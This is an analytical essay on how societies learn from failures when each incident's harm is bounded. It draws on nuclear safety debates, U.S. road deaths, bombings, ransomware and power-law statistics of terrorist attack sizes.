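# Bounded Harm per Incident and Societal Learning by Trial and Error

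## What is societal trial and error, and what does it require?

Societal trial and error is the practice of going ahead with an activity and correcting it after failures reveal its dangers. Cars, steam boilers, medicines and computer networks all became safer partly in this way. People built things, some failed, and other people changed the design or the rules, without anyone having to plan this as a method. For the practice to work, society must survive each failure and be able to find out what went wrong and act on it. Hardly anyone states this condition because it nearly always holds.

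When a car's brakes fail on a hill and the driver dies, the loss is total for her family but is one death among many for the country. American road deaths run at about 15 a year for every 100,000 people, according to a table at Econlib, an online economics library. The police and the manufacturer can examine the wreck, compare it with others of the same model and replace the bad part while everyone else goes on driving. If a reactor's core melts but the containment building (the sealed shell around the reactor) holds, the accident resembles the car crash but is far more expensive. If the shell fails upwind of a large city, the same initial fault can empty a region for decades. A country can learn from thousands of brake failures, but it could withstand few failed containments while it worked out how to prevent them.

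An incident is one failure, attack or accident with a common cause, together with all the harm that follows from it. A nuclear meltdown is therefore a single incident, however many people it displaces, while a year of American road deaths consists of tens of thousands of incidents.

### The learning loop

Learning from failure is a repeating process. Somebody notices a failure, investigators trace its cause, and engineers, firms or legislators make a correction. People then find out through further use whether the correction works or has introduced a new fault.

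The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, described in *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994), shows how one round of trial and error can reveal a widespread weakness that prior calculation missed. Someone using a candle to look for leaks started a serious fire. The Reactor Safety Study, the main American attempt to calculate the odds of a reactor accident, had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident. When engineers tested the plants' electrical safety systems with this kind of fire in mind, they found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

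Krohn and Weyer, two German sociologists, also explain why laboratories can tolerate so many mistakes. Experimenters work on the understanding that they can reverse or interrupt whatever they start, or that its effects will be too small to matter outside. People who use a new technology in ordinary life are also running an experiment, but without these safeguards. Testing a safety theory therefore requires the accidents that the theory is meant to prevent.

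Harm that is too large affects some steps of the loop more than others. Noticing the failure may even become easier. Tracing its causes gets harder, because investigators need evidence they can reach, time to study it and similar cases for comparison, and a lone catastrophe gives them one case with many candidate causes. The search can go wrong even after ordinary accidents. In Inkstick's *Accidents, Paradoxes and the Epistemic Future of Nuclear Policy*, a nuclear engineer observes that people settle on some causes and gradually forget the rest. Correction requires money, skilled staff and a working government, and a large enough disaster takes away all three. Testing the correction requires further use, so a society that survives a disaster can still lose this step if it gives up the activity or makes failures so rare that nobody will live to see whether the correction helped.

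### Large, heavy-tailed, without a known limit, irrecoverable

Discussions of catastrophe often run four properties of harm together. Each affects the loop differently, and a harm can have one without the others.

The simplest requirement is that each incident be limited in size. The crash of a full airliner is a large harm, but the number of deaths has an obvious limit and air travel resumes the next day. When a British Midland Boeing 737 crashed in January 1989, more than forty people died after one engine failed and the crew shut down the other. Krohn and Weyer treat the flight as an unintended test of a combination of faults for which nobody could realistically have trained the crew. Terrible as the crash was, the airline industry was still able to learn from it.

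Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for much of the total, so the term describes a series of losses rather than a single accident. If an insurer covers ten thousand warehouses and two large fires cost it more than all its other claims combined, its losses are heavy-tailed, even if each policy caps the payout for any one fire. When losses are heavy-tailed, a run of quiet years is weak evidence about the next loss.

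Bounded harm has a ceiling low enough for society to absorb the loss, investigate and correct what went wrong. A guarantee that an accident will kill no more than half the population sets a limit, but one too high to be useful. Harm is potentially unbounded when nobody can show that it would stop before society could no longer respond. This describes what is known in advance, so the harm that actually occurs may still be modest. In 1948, when farmers were just starting to use the insecticide DDT, the American Medical Association warned that its chronic effects were "entirely unexplored". It did not claim that they were huge.

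Harm is irrecoverable when there is no way back to the earlier state, or no way to try again. Such harm can be tiny, as when a fire destroys the only copy of a parish register. It also depends on who has to recover, since the car industry can try again even when the driver on the hill cannot. Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist who did most to defend trial and error, built his case on this difference between the parts and the whole. In a passage quoted in Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, he wrote that if the parts of a system never face risks, the whole becomes unable to adapt to new dangers. His argument holds as long as a failing part does not destroy the whole. If it does, the system cannot learn from the failure, which is the situation described by the mathematics of ruin.

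### Wildavsky's case for error

On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky wrote to the journal *American Scientist*, where he had recently argued that trying to remove all risk is the riskiest course. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted this argument, though it seemed to. The title refers to the rule he opposed, which allows an activity only after somebody has shown it to be safe.

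His core claim was that there is no learning without error. Scientists advance by rejecting hypotheses, and voters by removing bad officials. If people may act only when they know how things will turn out, they can do nothing new, and the steam engine would never have been allowed. Early models of anything are unreliable, and their users suffer for it. Later models are better because of what went wrong with the early ones, so without the early models there would be nothing to learn from.

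In a less familiar part of the letter, Wildavsky argued that prevention can cause the kind of large, shared failure its advocates fear. Proving that no harm will occur means ruling out one imagined danger after another, which costs so much that small organisations drop out. The large ones that remain tend to respond to trouble in the same way. Wildavsky accepted that the dangers they had foreseen would become less likely, but he expected an unforeseen one to do catastrophic damage, because the society would have spent its reserves on prevention and relied entirely on a uniform response.

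He framed the choice as one between anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, and resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected damage and recover from it. In their article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky say that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedy would work. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it does require general resources that people can turn to unexpected problems, such as wealth, knowledge, organisation, energy and communication.

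Wildavsky wrote in the letter that relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond. He would guard in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils, and he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. According to the publisher's description of his later book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), he also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner had stated this exception most clearly in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), where they imagined a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. Such a society, they wrote, would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". But they warned that a society can exhaust itself preparing for nightmares that might occur, because these are unlimited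 in number, unlike the evils that actually appear.

This concession is bigger than its place in his work suggests. It means that whether trial and error is appropriate depends on how large and widespread the error could be, which somebody has to judge before the trial begins.

### Häfele's case against learning from reactor accidents

Wolf Häfele, a physicist who had led nuclear programmes in West Germany, had already denied that reactors met the condition, though he did not oppose nuclear power. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (Häfele, 1973), he set out to explain why engineers kept having such strange and unending arguments with the public about nuclear power.

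He began with the distinction in physics between general laws and the conditions of a particular case. Newton's laws describe how all apples fall, but to predict the fall of one apple a physicist must also measure where it is and how it is moving at a given moment. Similarly, engineers may understand the laws that govern a control rod very well and still not know every detail of a particular rod and its surroundings. By adding back-up systems they can reduce the probability of failure below any number they choose, but never to zero, because they can never measure all such conditions completely.

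Engineers have traditionally dealt with this remainder by trial and error. Häfele said they could not do so with reactors because the consequences would reach too far: "Every country is too small for that." He thought the globe itself would eventually be too small.

They test the parts instead. One team examines the pressure vessel and another the pumps. But predicting how the plant will behave from these tests requires a prior idea of how the parts will interact, and putting the parts together creates conditions that no separate test contained. Component tests therefore only approximate a test of the whole. Häfele saw a problem with closing this gap by testing larger and larger assemblies. The larger the test, the more its outcome depends on the details of that one occasion. A test of an entire plant would show only that this device worked at this place on this day. He suggested calling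 such tests "happenings".

The historical record supports his point about parts and wholes. *Making the accident hypothetical* (Goumri 2022) describes how American regulators in the 1960s generally counted an accident as credible if a single fault could cause it, and gave less and less weight to accidents that needed several independent faults at once. The Reactor Safety Study later found that the most likely routes to a meltdown involved multiple failures, and the accident at Three Mile Island followed such a route. Wildavsky, starting from his own position, reached a related view. *Nuclear Power Regulation*, which he wrote with Nichols, points out that every safety device added to a plant interacts with the rest of it, sometimes in ways that create a new danger.

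Häfele used the word "hypotheticality" for the condition of arguments that experience cannot settle. If a reactor has one chance in ten million of failing in a given year, a thousand such reactors would run for ten thousand years, on average, before one failed. That is too long for anyone to check the figure by waiting. In 1974 the French utility EDF estimated the chance of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year, while the American study's estimate was sixty times higher. No country had nearly enough operating experience to tell which was closer to the truth.

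The condition can arise without any catastrophe. Critics of the American radiation limits had calculated that a dose of 170 millirem a year to the whole population would cause 30,000 extra cancers. Häfele redid the calculation with different medical data and got about 4,000 a year. By his calculation, the 5 millirem limit that regulators later set would cause 120. But the experiments behind the calculation used doses of about 50 rem, ten thousand times that limit, and the United States already had 300,000 cancer cases a year. Nobody could have detected an extra 120 among them, so in this case the loop fails at the second step.

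Häfele proposed two substitutes for experience. The first, which he called "embedding," was to judge a new risk against risks that people already live with, such as natural radiation, which averages about 120 millirem a year. The second was formal debate of the kind that American licensing hearings required, where opponents force designers to answer specific objections by a deadline. He thought repeated rounds of argument could partly replace repeated trials. Goumri is more suspicious, and reads "hypotheticality" as a way to play down the danger so that the industry could grow. This suspicion has some merit. The parties to a debate can converge because they have found the truth or because they are tired of arguing over the same omissions, and without a test it is hard to tell which.

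### What each can say to the other

Three Mile Island is Wildavsky's best reply. Nearly half the core melted, but the United States was large enough to withstand the accident. The presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, found that the consequences for the public had been limited, and it called for better operator training and firmer control by the regulator. France's expert advisers maintained that their own safety principles still held, but the accident led them to pay new attention to the human side of running a plant. So engineers did learn part of reactor safety by trial and error, from the sort of accident that Häfele had ruled out as a way to learn.

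By Häfele's own standard, the Three Mile Island accident was a "happening", because one containment building held on one occasion. That is good evidence that a meltdown can be a bounded harm, but it does not establish a limit for the next one, at another plant with other faults. Häfele was too sweeping about accidents that stay inside the containment building, but the good outcome at Three Mile Island proves very little about accidents that escape it.

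Wildavsky would add that refusing a trial can also harm people, and Häfele was closer to him on this than the contrast between them suggests. Häfele accepted that some risk would always remain and wanted nuclear power compared with its rivals at full scale. He noted that a calculation like the critics' own put American deaths from sulphur dioxide, which comes largely from burning fossil fuel, at 60,000 a year. But he also placed very large-scale solar power in the hypothetical domain, because it might disturb the climate in ways nobody could test. If solar power belongs there too, Wildavsky and Weiner's warning about limitless nightmares should be taken seriously.

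A technology can also be built at different sizes. The New Atlantis' *Is Nuclear Returning Too Fast or Too Slow?* argues that large reactors allow "very few rolls of the dice" and recommends that the industry begin with small ones, much as wind turbine makers did. Häfele treated the scale of the trial as given. *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), by Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, examines how far regulators can shrink it.

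Häfele's strongest point against Wildavsky comes from his remarks on nuclear war. He wrote that a civilisation whose parts all depend on one another has no isolated areas left for instructive trial and error. Resilience depends on wealth, organisation and communication that survive outside the damaged area, so a society has nothing to recover with if the damage reaches everywhere. Seth Baum argues in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015) that, for a similar reason, resilience is less suited to threats far more powerful than humanity, such as superintelligent AI.

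Wildavsky's rule for such cases was to guard in advance against the most dangerous evils. Applying it requires identifying those evils before they happen, and he recognized the difficulty. "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left," he wrote in the 1979 letter. Häfele had explained in his paper why theory cannot settle such cases either.

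## How did societies learn from traffic deaths, bombings and ransomware?

Road crashes, bombings and ransomware attacks have happened often enough to show what trial and error achieves when society survives each failure. The harm from a single incident was limited in all three cases, though for different reasons. Societies learned more slowly and less evenly than the idea of a trial-and-error loop suggests.

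### Road traffic

A fatal car crash usually kills one person. For 2016, Wikipedia's *Motor vehicle fatality rate in U.S. by year* gives 37,461 deaths in 34,436 fatal crashes, or 1.09 deaths per crash. One of the worst American crashes happened near Carrollton, Kentucky, in 1988, when a drunk driver hit a church bus head-on and 27 people died in the fire.

The death toll of a crash stays low partly because a car has little kinetic energy. At 110 km/h, a 1.5-tonne car carries about as much energy as a sixth of a kilogram of TNT, and most of it goes into crushing nearby metal. Vehicles also move independently, so a driver who falls asleep in Ohio does not cause a crash in Texas. Cargo and crowds can make a crash much deadlier. More than 200 people died near Bahawalpur, Pakistan, in 2017 when a crashed fuel tanker caught fire while villagers were collecting the spilled petrol.

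The yearly total is far larger. The American figures below come from a Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) table, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026). The 2025 estimate comes from *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal agency that regulates car safety.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
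|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1941 | 38,142 | 11.43 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1992 | 39,250 | 1.75 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Traffic deaths per mile driven in the United States fell about 22-fold between 1921 and 2025. The annual number of deaths has fallen by only a third from its 1972 peak because Americans now drive far more.

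Accounts differ on how much of this was learning. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, published in 1999 by the CDC, the American public health agency, counts the falling death rate among the century's public health achievements. Richter, Barach and colleagues, in *Death and injury from motor vehicle crashes*, call the same record a failure. They point out that most of the fall came before 1966, when Congress first gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars, and that the number of deaths stopped falling after 1991.

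The table supports them on timing. The rate fell by about 3.2 percent a year from 1921 to 1966 and by 2.7 percent a year from 1966 to 2025. But it rose in the five years before the 1966 laws and fell by 41 percent in the ten years after them. Some of that fall was luck, because Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour during the oil shortage of 1974 to save fuel, and road deaths dropped by 16 percent in a year when driving dropped by 2.5 percent.

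A formula from 1949 gives a rough way to separate the effect of the laws from that of growing familiarity with cars. The British statistician Reuben Smeed compared twenty countries and found that deaths per vehicle fell as vehicles became more common, roughly as 0.0003 × (vehicles per person)^(−2/3). For the United States, his formula gives about 49 deaths per 100,000 vehicles in 1966, when the actual figure was 54, and 33 in 2024, when the actual figure was 13. So until 1966 the American death rate was about what the formula predicts for a country with so many cars, and afterwards it fell well below that. Better ambulances and hospitals must account for part of the difference, but the timing fits the new standards, which from 1968 required seat belts and collapsible steering columns.

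Learning also required good records of crashes. Even the number of deaths used to vary by source. Reese's *Motor Vehicle Accident Deaths in the United States, 1950-67* gives 53,041 deaths for 1966, over 2,000 more than the highway administration's count. In 1975 NHTSA began a national database of every fatal crash on a public road, with details such as where each person sat and whether they wore a belt.

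Leonard Evans, a physicist at General Motors, used this database in the 1980s to measure how well seat belts prevent deaths. Careful drivers may be more likely to buckle up, so comparing drivers who wore belts with drivers who did not could have been misleading. Evans instead took crashes in which a belted driver sat beside an unbelted passenger and calculated the ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths, then did the same for crashes in which neither wore a belt. Both people in a car go through the same crash, so the difference between the ratios shows the effect of the belt. He estimated that wearing a belt cut a driver's risk of death by about 43 percent.

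This kind of work depends on having thousands of small events. If crashes happen independently, a yearly total near 36,640 varies by chance by about 200, roughly its square root. That is half a percent, so a safety measure that saves one life in fifty will soon be detectable. If the same number of people died in ten disasters a year, the number of disasters would vary by chance by about a third, and nobody could detect the same improvement for generations. Even in road deaths, small changes are hard to distinguish from chance. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that deaths fell by 2.5 percent in the first half of 2026 but by only 0.2 percent in the second quarter. The first fall is a little larger than chance would usually produce, but the second is indistinguishable from no change.

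The many small events also exposed faults in the corrections. Air bags saved adults but killed some small children in crashes mild enough to survive, and in 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers fit weaker ones. Corrections also take years to reach the road. The Carrollton bus had a chassis built days before a federal standard for school-bus fuel systems took effect in 1977, and it was still carrying passengers eleven years later.

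### Bombings

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and it gave small groups a portable way to wreck buildings. Between 1881 and 1885, Irish republicans used it against railway stations, the Tower of London and the House of Commons. The attacks killed very few people, and some of the dead were bombers. Britain had licensed explosives factories and stores since 1875, mainly because of industrial accidents. Less than a month after a bomb damaged government offices in Whitehall in March 1883, Parliament made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances.

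The United States took much longer to control explosives. In September 1920 somebody left a horse-drawn wagon full of dynamite and iron weights on Wall Street, and the explosion killed 38 people. Workers cleared the street overnight so that the financial district could open in the morning, sweeping away much of the evidence. The district could recover so easily that people put reopening ahead of the investigation, and the police never solved the case. Lasting federal licensing of explosives dealers began only in 1970, during a wave of political bombings. Over eighteen months in 1971 and 1972, the FBI counted more than 2,500 bombings, most of which killed nobody.

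On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people with a bomb in a rented truck outside a federal office building in Oklahoma City. The bomb contained about two tonnes of explosive, mostly ammonium nitrate fertiliser. Single vehicle bombs have killed more people elsewhere, including nearly 600 in Mogadishu in 2017. In most years, though, bombs kill fewer Americans than traffic crashes do in one day.

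Chemistry and geometry limit the damage a bomb can do. A kilogram of explosive releases a fixed amount of energy, and the blast spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it does a given level of damage grows only with the cube root of the explosive's weight. To double that distance, a bomber needs eight times as much explosive. By the same rule, barriers that keep a truck bomb twice as far from a building protect it about as well as removing seven-eighths of the explosive would.

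But a building's collapse can multiply the harm from a bomb. Nearly nine in ten people in the collapsed part of the Oklahoma City building died, compared with about one in twenty in the rest of it. Engineers traced the collapse to the failure of three columns that held up a large beam, and concluded that reinforcement common in earthquake zones would have kept much of the building standing. Within months of the bombing, the federal government drew up minimum security standards for its offices, and later designs set buildings farther from the street.

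The United States was slow to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate fertiliser. In August 1970, four men blew up a university building in Wisconsin with a van full of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, killing a researcher. The explosives licensing law passed that autumn did not cover ammonium nitrate sold as fertiliser. Congress ordered a registration scheme for its sale in 2007, twelve years after the Oklahoma City bombing. The Department of Homeland Security proposed detailed rules in 2011 but had still not completed them a decade later.

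Bombers also learn. When Northern Ireland restricted pure ammonium nitrate, the IRA learned to make explosives from the diluted fertiliser that shops still sold. The hijackers of September 2001 didn't need a bomb, because tall buildings and airliners full of fuel supplied the energy. Limiting the power of a single device therefore limits the harm from an attack less reliably than it seems to, and the sizes of terrorist attacks are heavy-tailed, with a few far larger than the rest.

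### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key needed to unlock them. Most gangs now also copy the data first and threaten to publish it.

Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey by a security company, puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident. The largest cases cost over a thousand times as much. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

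Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransomware victims worldwide paid $567 million in 2022 and a record $1.1 billion in 2023, according to IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story*. The Record gives totals of $892 million for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025, and Chainalysis expects to revise the 2025 figure to around $900 million. These totals leave out lost work and repairs. The casino company MGM refused to pay a ransom and still lost over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

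In May 2021 criminals broke into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast, through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, but the attackers' decryption tool was so slow that the company kept restoring from its own backups. The gang, DarkSide, said it wanted money and had not meant to cause trouble for society. It had a practical reason to say this, because the fuel shortages brought the FBI after it. The Justice Department soon recovered about half the ransom. Within three weeks of the attack the government ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents within twelve hours, and it issued further security orders that summer.

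In February 2024 another gang, ALPHV, broke into Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of American medicine. The attackers again got in through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The pipeline operators' lesson had been public for almost three years, but Change Healthcare had not applied it to this service. Pharmacies and hospitals went weeks without normal payments, and the attackers took data on about 190 million people. The parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and put the total cost for the year at about $3 billion. Ten months after the attack, the health department proposed requiring a second proof of identity across the industry.

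Requiring a second check at login is losing some of its value, even at companies that have adopted it. Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026) reports that stolen or guessed credentials are still the most common way into large companies. Nearly all the companies that lost control of an account this way had some form of second check switched on, and attackers encrypted data at about two-thirds of those companies. Unlike road hazards, criminals study the defences against them, so a correction that works this year may fail the next.

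Backups have worked better. Help Net Security reports that about two-thirds of large companies whose data attackers had encrypted used backups to restore it, and that more than half recovered within a week. According to DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026), more victims are refusing to pay because they have backups that intruders cannot overwrite and because of laws against paying.

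Estimates conflict on how many ransomware victims pay. Chainalysis found that the share who paid fell from 78.9 percent in 2022 to 28.8 percent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. But the sharpest drop came in a year when the number of attacks claimed by gangs rose by half, and gangs exaggerate, so the drop may be overstated. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that one gang padded its list in 2026 with what appeared to be old cases. Sophos asked only victims whose files had been encrypted and found that 48 percent had paid, about the average for the past four years.

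Both findings can be right if most of the new refusals come from victims whose data was copied but who could still use it. *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), by Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, describes five campaigns by the gang CL0P. In each, the gang exploited an unknown flaw in widely used business software, stole data from the software's users and threatened each of them separately. About a quarter of the victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021. By the fifth, in late 2025, the method was becoming less effective. Victims had as good a chance to learn as they were likely to get, because the gang had repeated almost the same attack for nearly five years.

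### Limits that people built

People created many of these limits. The energy in a moving car grows with the square of its speed, so a speed limit also limits that energy. Engineers separated oncoming lanes and put up guardrails, which kept one driver's mistake from killing people on the other side.

Explosives show most clearly how nature and policy together limit the harm a bomber can do. In 1947 about 2,300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded on a ship at Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. The cargo was roughly a thousand times the size of the Oklahoma City bomb, so by the cube-root rule it could cause the same damage about ten times as far away. Chemistry fixes the energy in each kilogram, but licences, locked stores and suspicious dealers help limit how many kilograms a bomber can get.

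Little naturally limits the harm from a ransomware attack. Victims can limit it by keeping backups, which give them a chance to restore their data but can't undo the publication of stolen medical records. In ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), a Coveware specialist says that attackers stole data in 97 percent of the firm's recent cases and that one victim paid eight times.

The attacker's wish to be paid is the least dependable limit on harm, because motives vary and can change. Gangs that want money need their victims to survive and pay, and they need to avoid becoming a priority for governments. In December 2023 American police disrupted the ransomware gang ALPHV. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, links the action to a fall in reported American payments from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million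 in 2024. But American security agencies reported that ALPHV's administrator responded by encouraging its partners to attack hospitals. The attack on Change Healthcare came two months after the police operation. Attackers who do not want money lack this restraint, as the destructive malware NotPetya had shown in 2017.

This objection is correct, but it is compatible with learning by trial and error. People could build better limits because cruder ones had let them survive the early failures. Dynamite was weak enough that Parliament could still legislate after the explosion in Whitehall. If a technology's first failure could be too large to survive, its users would have to build the limit before they had any failures to learn from.

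### The price of steady losses

About four million people died on American roads between 1900 and 2024, according to the highway administration's figures, some 1.5 million of them before the safety laws of 1966. Americans made their roads safer by learning from these deaths, but many of the deaths were not necessary for that learning. Ford sold seat belts and padded dashboards as options in 1956, when the case for them was already good. The federal government did not gain the power to require them until 1966, and about 390,000 people died on American roads in the meantime.

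Britain learned much faster than the United States from the same kind of crash. Our World in Data's *How Great Britain reduced motor vehicle deaths 22-fold over 75 years* (2025) finds a 22-fold fall in deaths per mile since 1950. The American rate fell less than sevenfold over the same period. If the United States had cut its 1950 rate as much as Britain did, about 11,000 people would have died on its roads in 2024 instead of 39,254. Differences in geography and in how people travel explain some of the gap, but the size of a single crash explains none of it. The limited harm from each crash gave both countries the chance to learn but put little pressure on either to do so quickly.

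Tolerating steady losses also made the danger from ransomware worse. Coveware estimates that the gang CL0P made tens of millions of dollars from its first mass theft, which used a software flaw that reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Paying seemed sensible to each company that did it, but the payments gave CL0P the money and the motive to try four more times. Gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, a quarterly record, according to Help Net Security.

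Wildavsky's point about what is lost by refusing a trial surely holds for cars as a whole, since few people would give up driving to avoid its deaths. But most of the delays here were in adopting a particular remedy that people already understood, and waiting for it taught them nothing new. Potter reports that in November 2026 NHTSA postponed by two years its requirement that new cars and other light vehicles have automatic emergency braking. The agency itself had estimated that the rule would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully in force.

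## What can past losses tell us when a few events cause most of the damage?

American road deaths in one year are a good guide to the next because no single crash is large enough to change the total much. Terrorism deaths are harder to predict this way because a single attack can add substantially to the total. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2006, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, about 7 percent of all the deaths in the series. An average calculated the day before would have left out the deadliest attack. How far a record of losses can mislead depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

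### The tail exponent

Many kinds of loss roughly follow a power law above some minimum size m:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

The left side is the chance that a loss exceeds x. The tail exponent, a, sets how fast this chance falls as x grows. Doubling x halves the chance if a is 1 and cuts it to an eighth if a is 3, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

A bell curve falls much faster than any power law. Clauset and colleagues illustrate the difference with the 600 largest American cities in the 2000 census, which had an average population of about 166,000. If city sizes followed a bell curve, the largest would be about the size of Indianapolis, with 780,000 people, but New York had 8 million.

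Under a power law, the average loss is m × a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite if a is 1 or less. When a is exactly 1, for example, losses between 1,000 and 2,000 are half as common as losses between 500 and 1,000 but twice as large, so both groups add the same amount to the average. Each further doubling adds that amount again, without limit. The variance, which measures how widely losses scatter around their average, depends on squared losses, so it is infinite when a is 2 or less. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) gives the general rule that the average of losses each raised to the power p is finite only if a is greater than p.

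The average loss can be infinite even when every individual loss is finite. In that case, the average of the losses so far never settles, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to raise it substantially. When a lies between 1 and 2, the average does settle, but slowly, and the usual margin of error means little because statisticians calculate it from the variance, which is infinite in this range.

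### The next record

Suppose that n independent losses have all followed the same power law. The chance that the next one will be more than k times the largest so far turns out to be very simple. Each of the n + 1 losses, counting the one to come, is equally likely to be the largest, so the next loss has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of breaking the record at all. Under a power law, multiplying any threshold by k multiplies the chance of exceeding it by k^(−a), wherever the threshold lies. The chance of beating the record by a factor of k is therefore:

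k^(−a)/(n + 1)

The table applies this to a hundred past losses and a next loss more than ten times the largest of them. It also gives the true average loss and the share, 100^(1−a), of that average that comes from losses over a hundred times the minimum.

| Tail exponent a | Average loss | Share of the average from losses above 100m | Chance that the next loss is over 10 times the record |
|---|---|---|---|
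| 1.1 | 11m | 63% | 0.08% |
| 1.4 | 3.5m | 16% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 2m | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1.5m | 0.01% | 0.001% |

All the chances in the last column are small, but the chance for a = 1.1 is about eighty times the chance for a = 3, and rare losses affect the average much more when a = 1.1. In that case, losses above 100m supply most of the average, yet only one loss in 158 is that large. A run of a hundred losses has a 53 percent chance of containing none. People with such a run would typically estimate the average loss at about 4m instead of the true 11m, even with accurate records and correct arithmetic.

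When a few events cause most of the damage, most people who judge the danger from their own experience will underestimate it, and an unlucky few will greatly overestimate it. This most affects the last step of trial and error, checking whether a correction worked. If a government changes its counter-terrorism laws and ten quiet years follow, it should have expected nearly the same without the change.

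### Attacks that kill thousands

Clauset and colleagues found that the 547 terrorist attacks with at least 12 deaths fit a power law with a tail exponent of 1.38. (They report 2.38, the exponent of the density, which is one higher.) With that exponent, the number of deaths per attack has a finite mean and an infinite variance. Their database treats each target, city and day separately, so 11 September counts as three events. Counted as one, it would be somewhat larger than the largest of the three.

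Bombings have heavy tails too. Attacks with explosives had an exponent of 1.52 when the dead and injured were counted together. The average explosive attack killed or injured 19 people, but the car bombing in Nairobi in August 1998 killed or injured more than 5,200. Chemistry limits the energy in a bomb but not the number of people nearby. In the industrialised OECD countries, attacks of all kinds were less frequent than elsewhere but had a heavier tail, with an exponent of 1.02 compared with 1.51 elsewhere.

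Political scientists had paid little attention to the fact that a few terrorist attacks cause most of the deaths. Clauset and colleagues took a respected model that used factors such as a country's income and political institutions to predict how many attacks it would suffer, and refitted it to predict deaths. The refitted model predicted fewer than ten deaths for every attack.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the size of the New York attack was. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack so that it could not influence the answer. They then drew a random list of the same length from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, fitted a tail to it, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 people or more. They did this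 10,000 times for each kind of tail and used the spread of the results to get a 90 percent interval.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The stretched exponential and log-normal curves can look like a power law over a limited range but eventually fall faster. The 2007 paper had rejected the log-normal, but Clauset and Woodard, using a different test, could not rule it out.

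The power-law figure is easy to check by hand. During the period, 994 attacks killed at least ten people. With an exponent of 1.4, the chance that any one of them would kill 2,749 or more was (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about one in 2,600. Across 994 attacks, that gives a 32 percent chance of at least one that large. The New York attack killed about 5.5 times as many people as the next largest, a set of truck bombs that killed about 500 in Sinjar, Iraq. A gap that large is not extraordinary under a power law. The probability that the largest event is more than k times the second largest is k^(−a), where a is the exponent, which is about 9 percent for k = 5.5.

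Using only attacks from before 1998, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of an attack as large as September 11 at 48 percent, with an interval of 31 to 61 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with the others, because most of those earlier attacks were international, and international attacks have a heavier tail. Even so, the evidence was available three years before September 11. It was in the relative numbers of attacks with ten, fifty and two hundred deaths, and could not be seen in the average or the previous record. The sizes of the smaller bombings of the 1990s gave no reason to think that attacks would stop at hundreds of deaths, even though the harm looked bounded because the largest bombings had killed that many.

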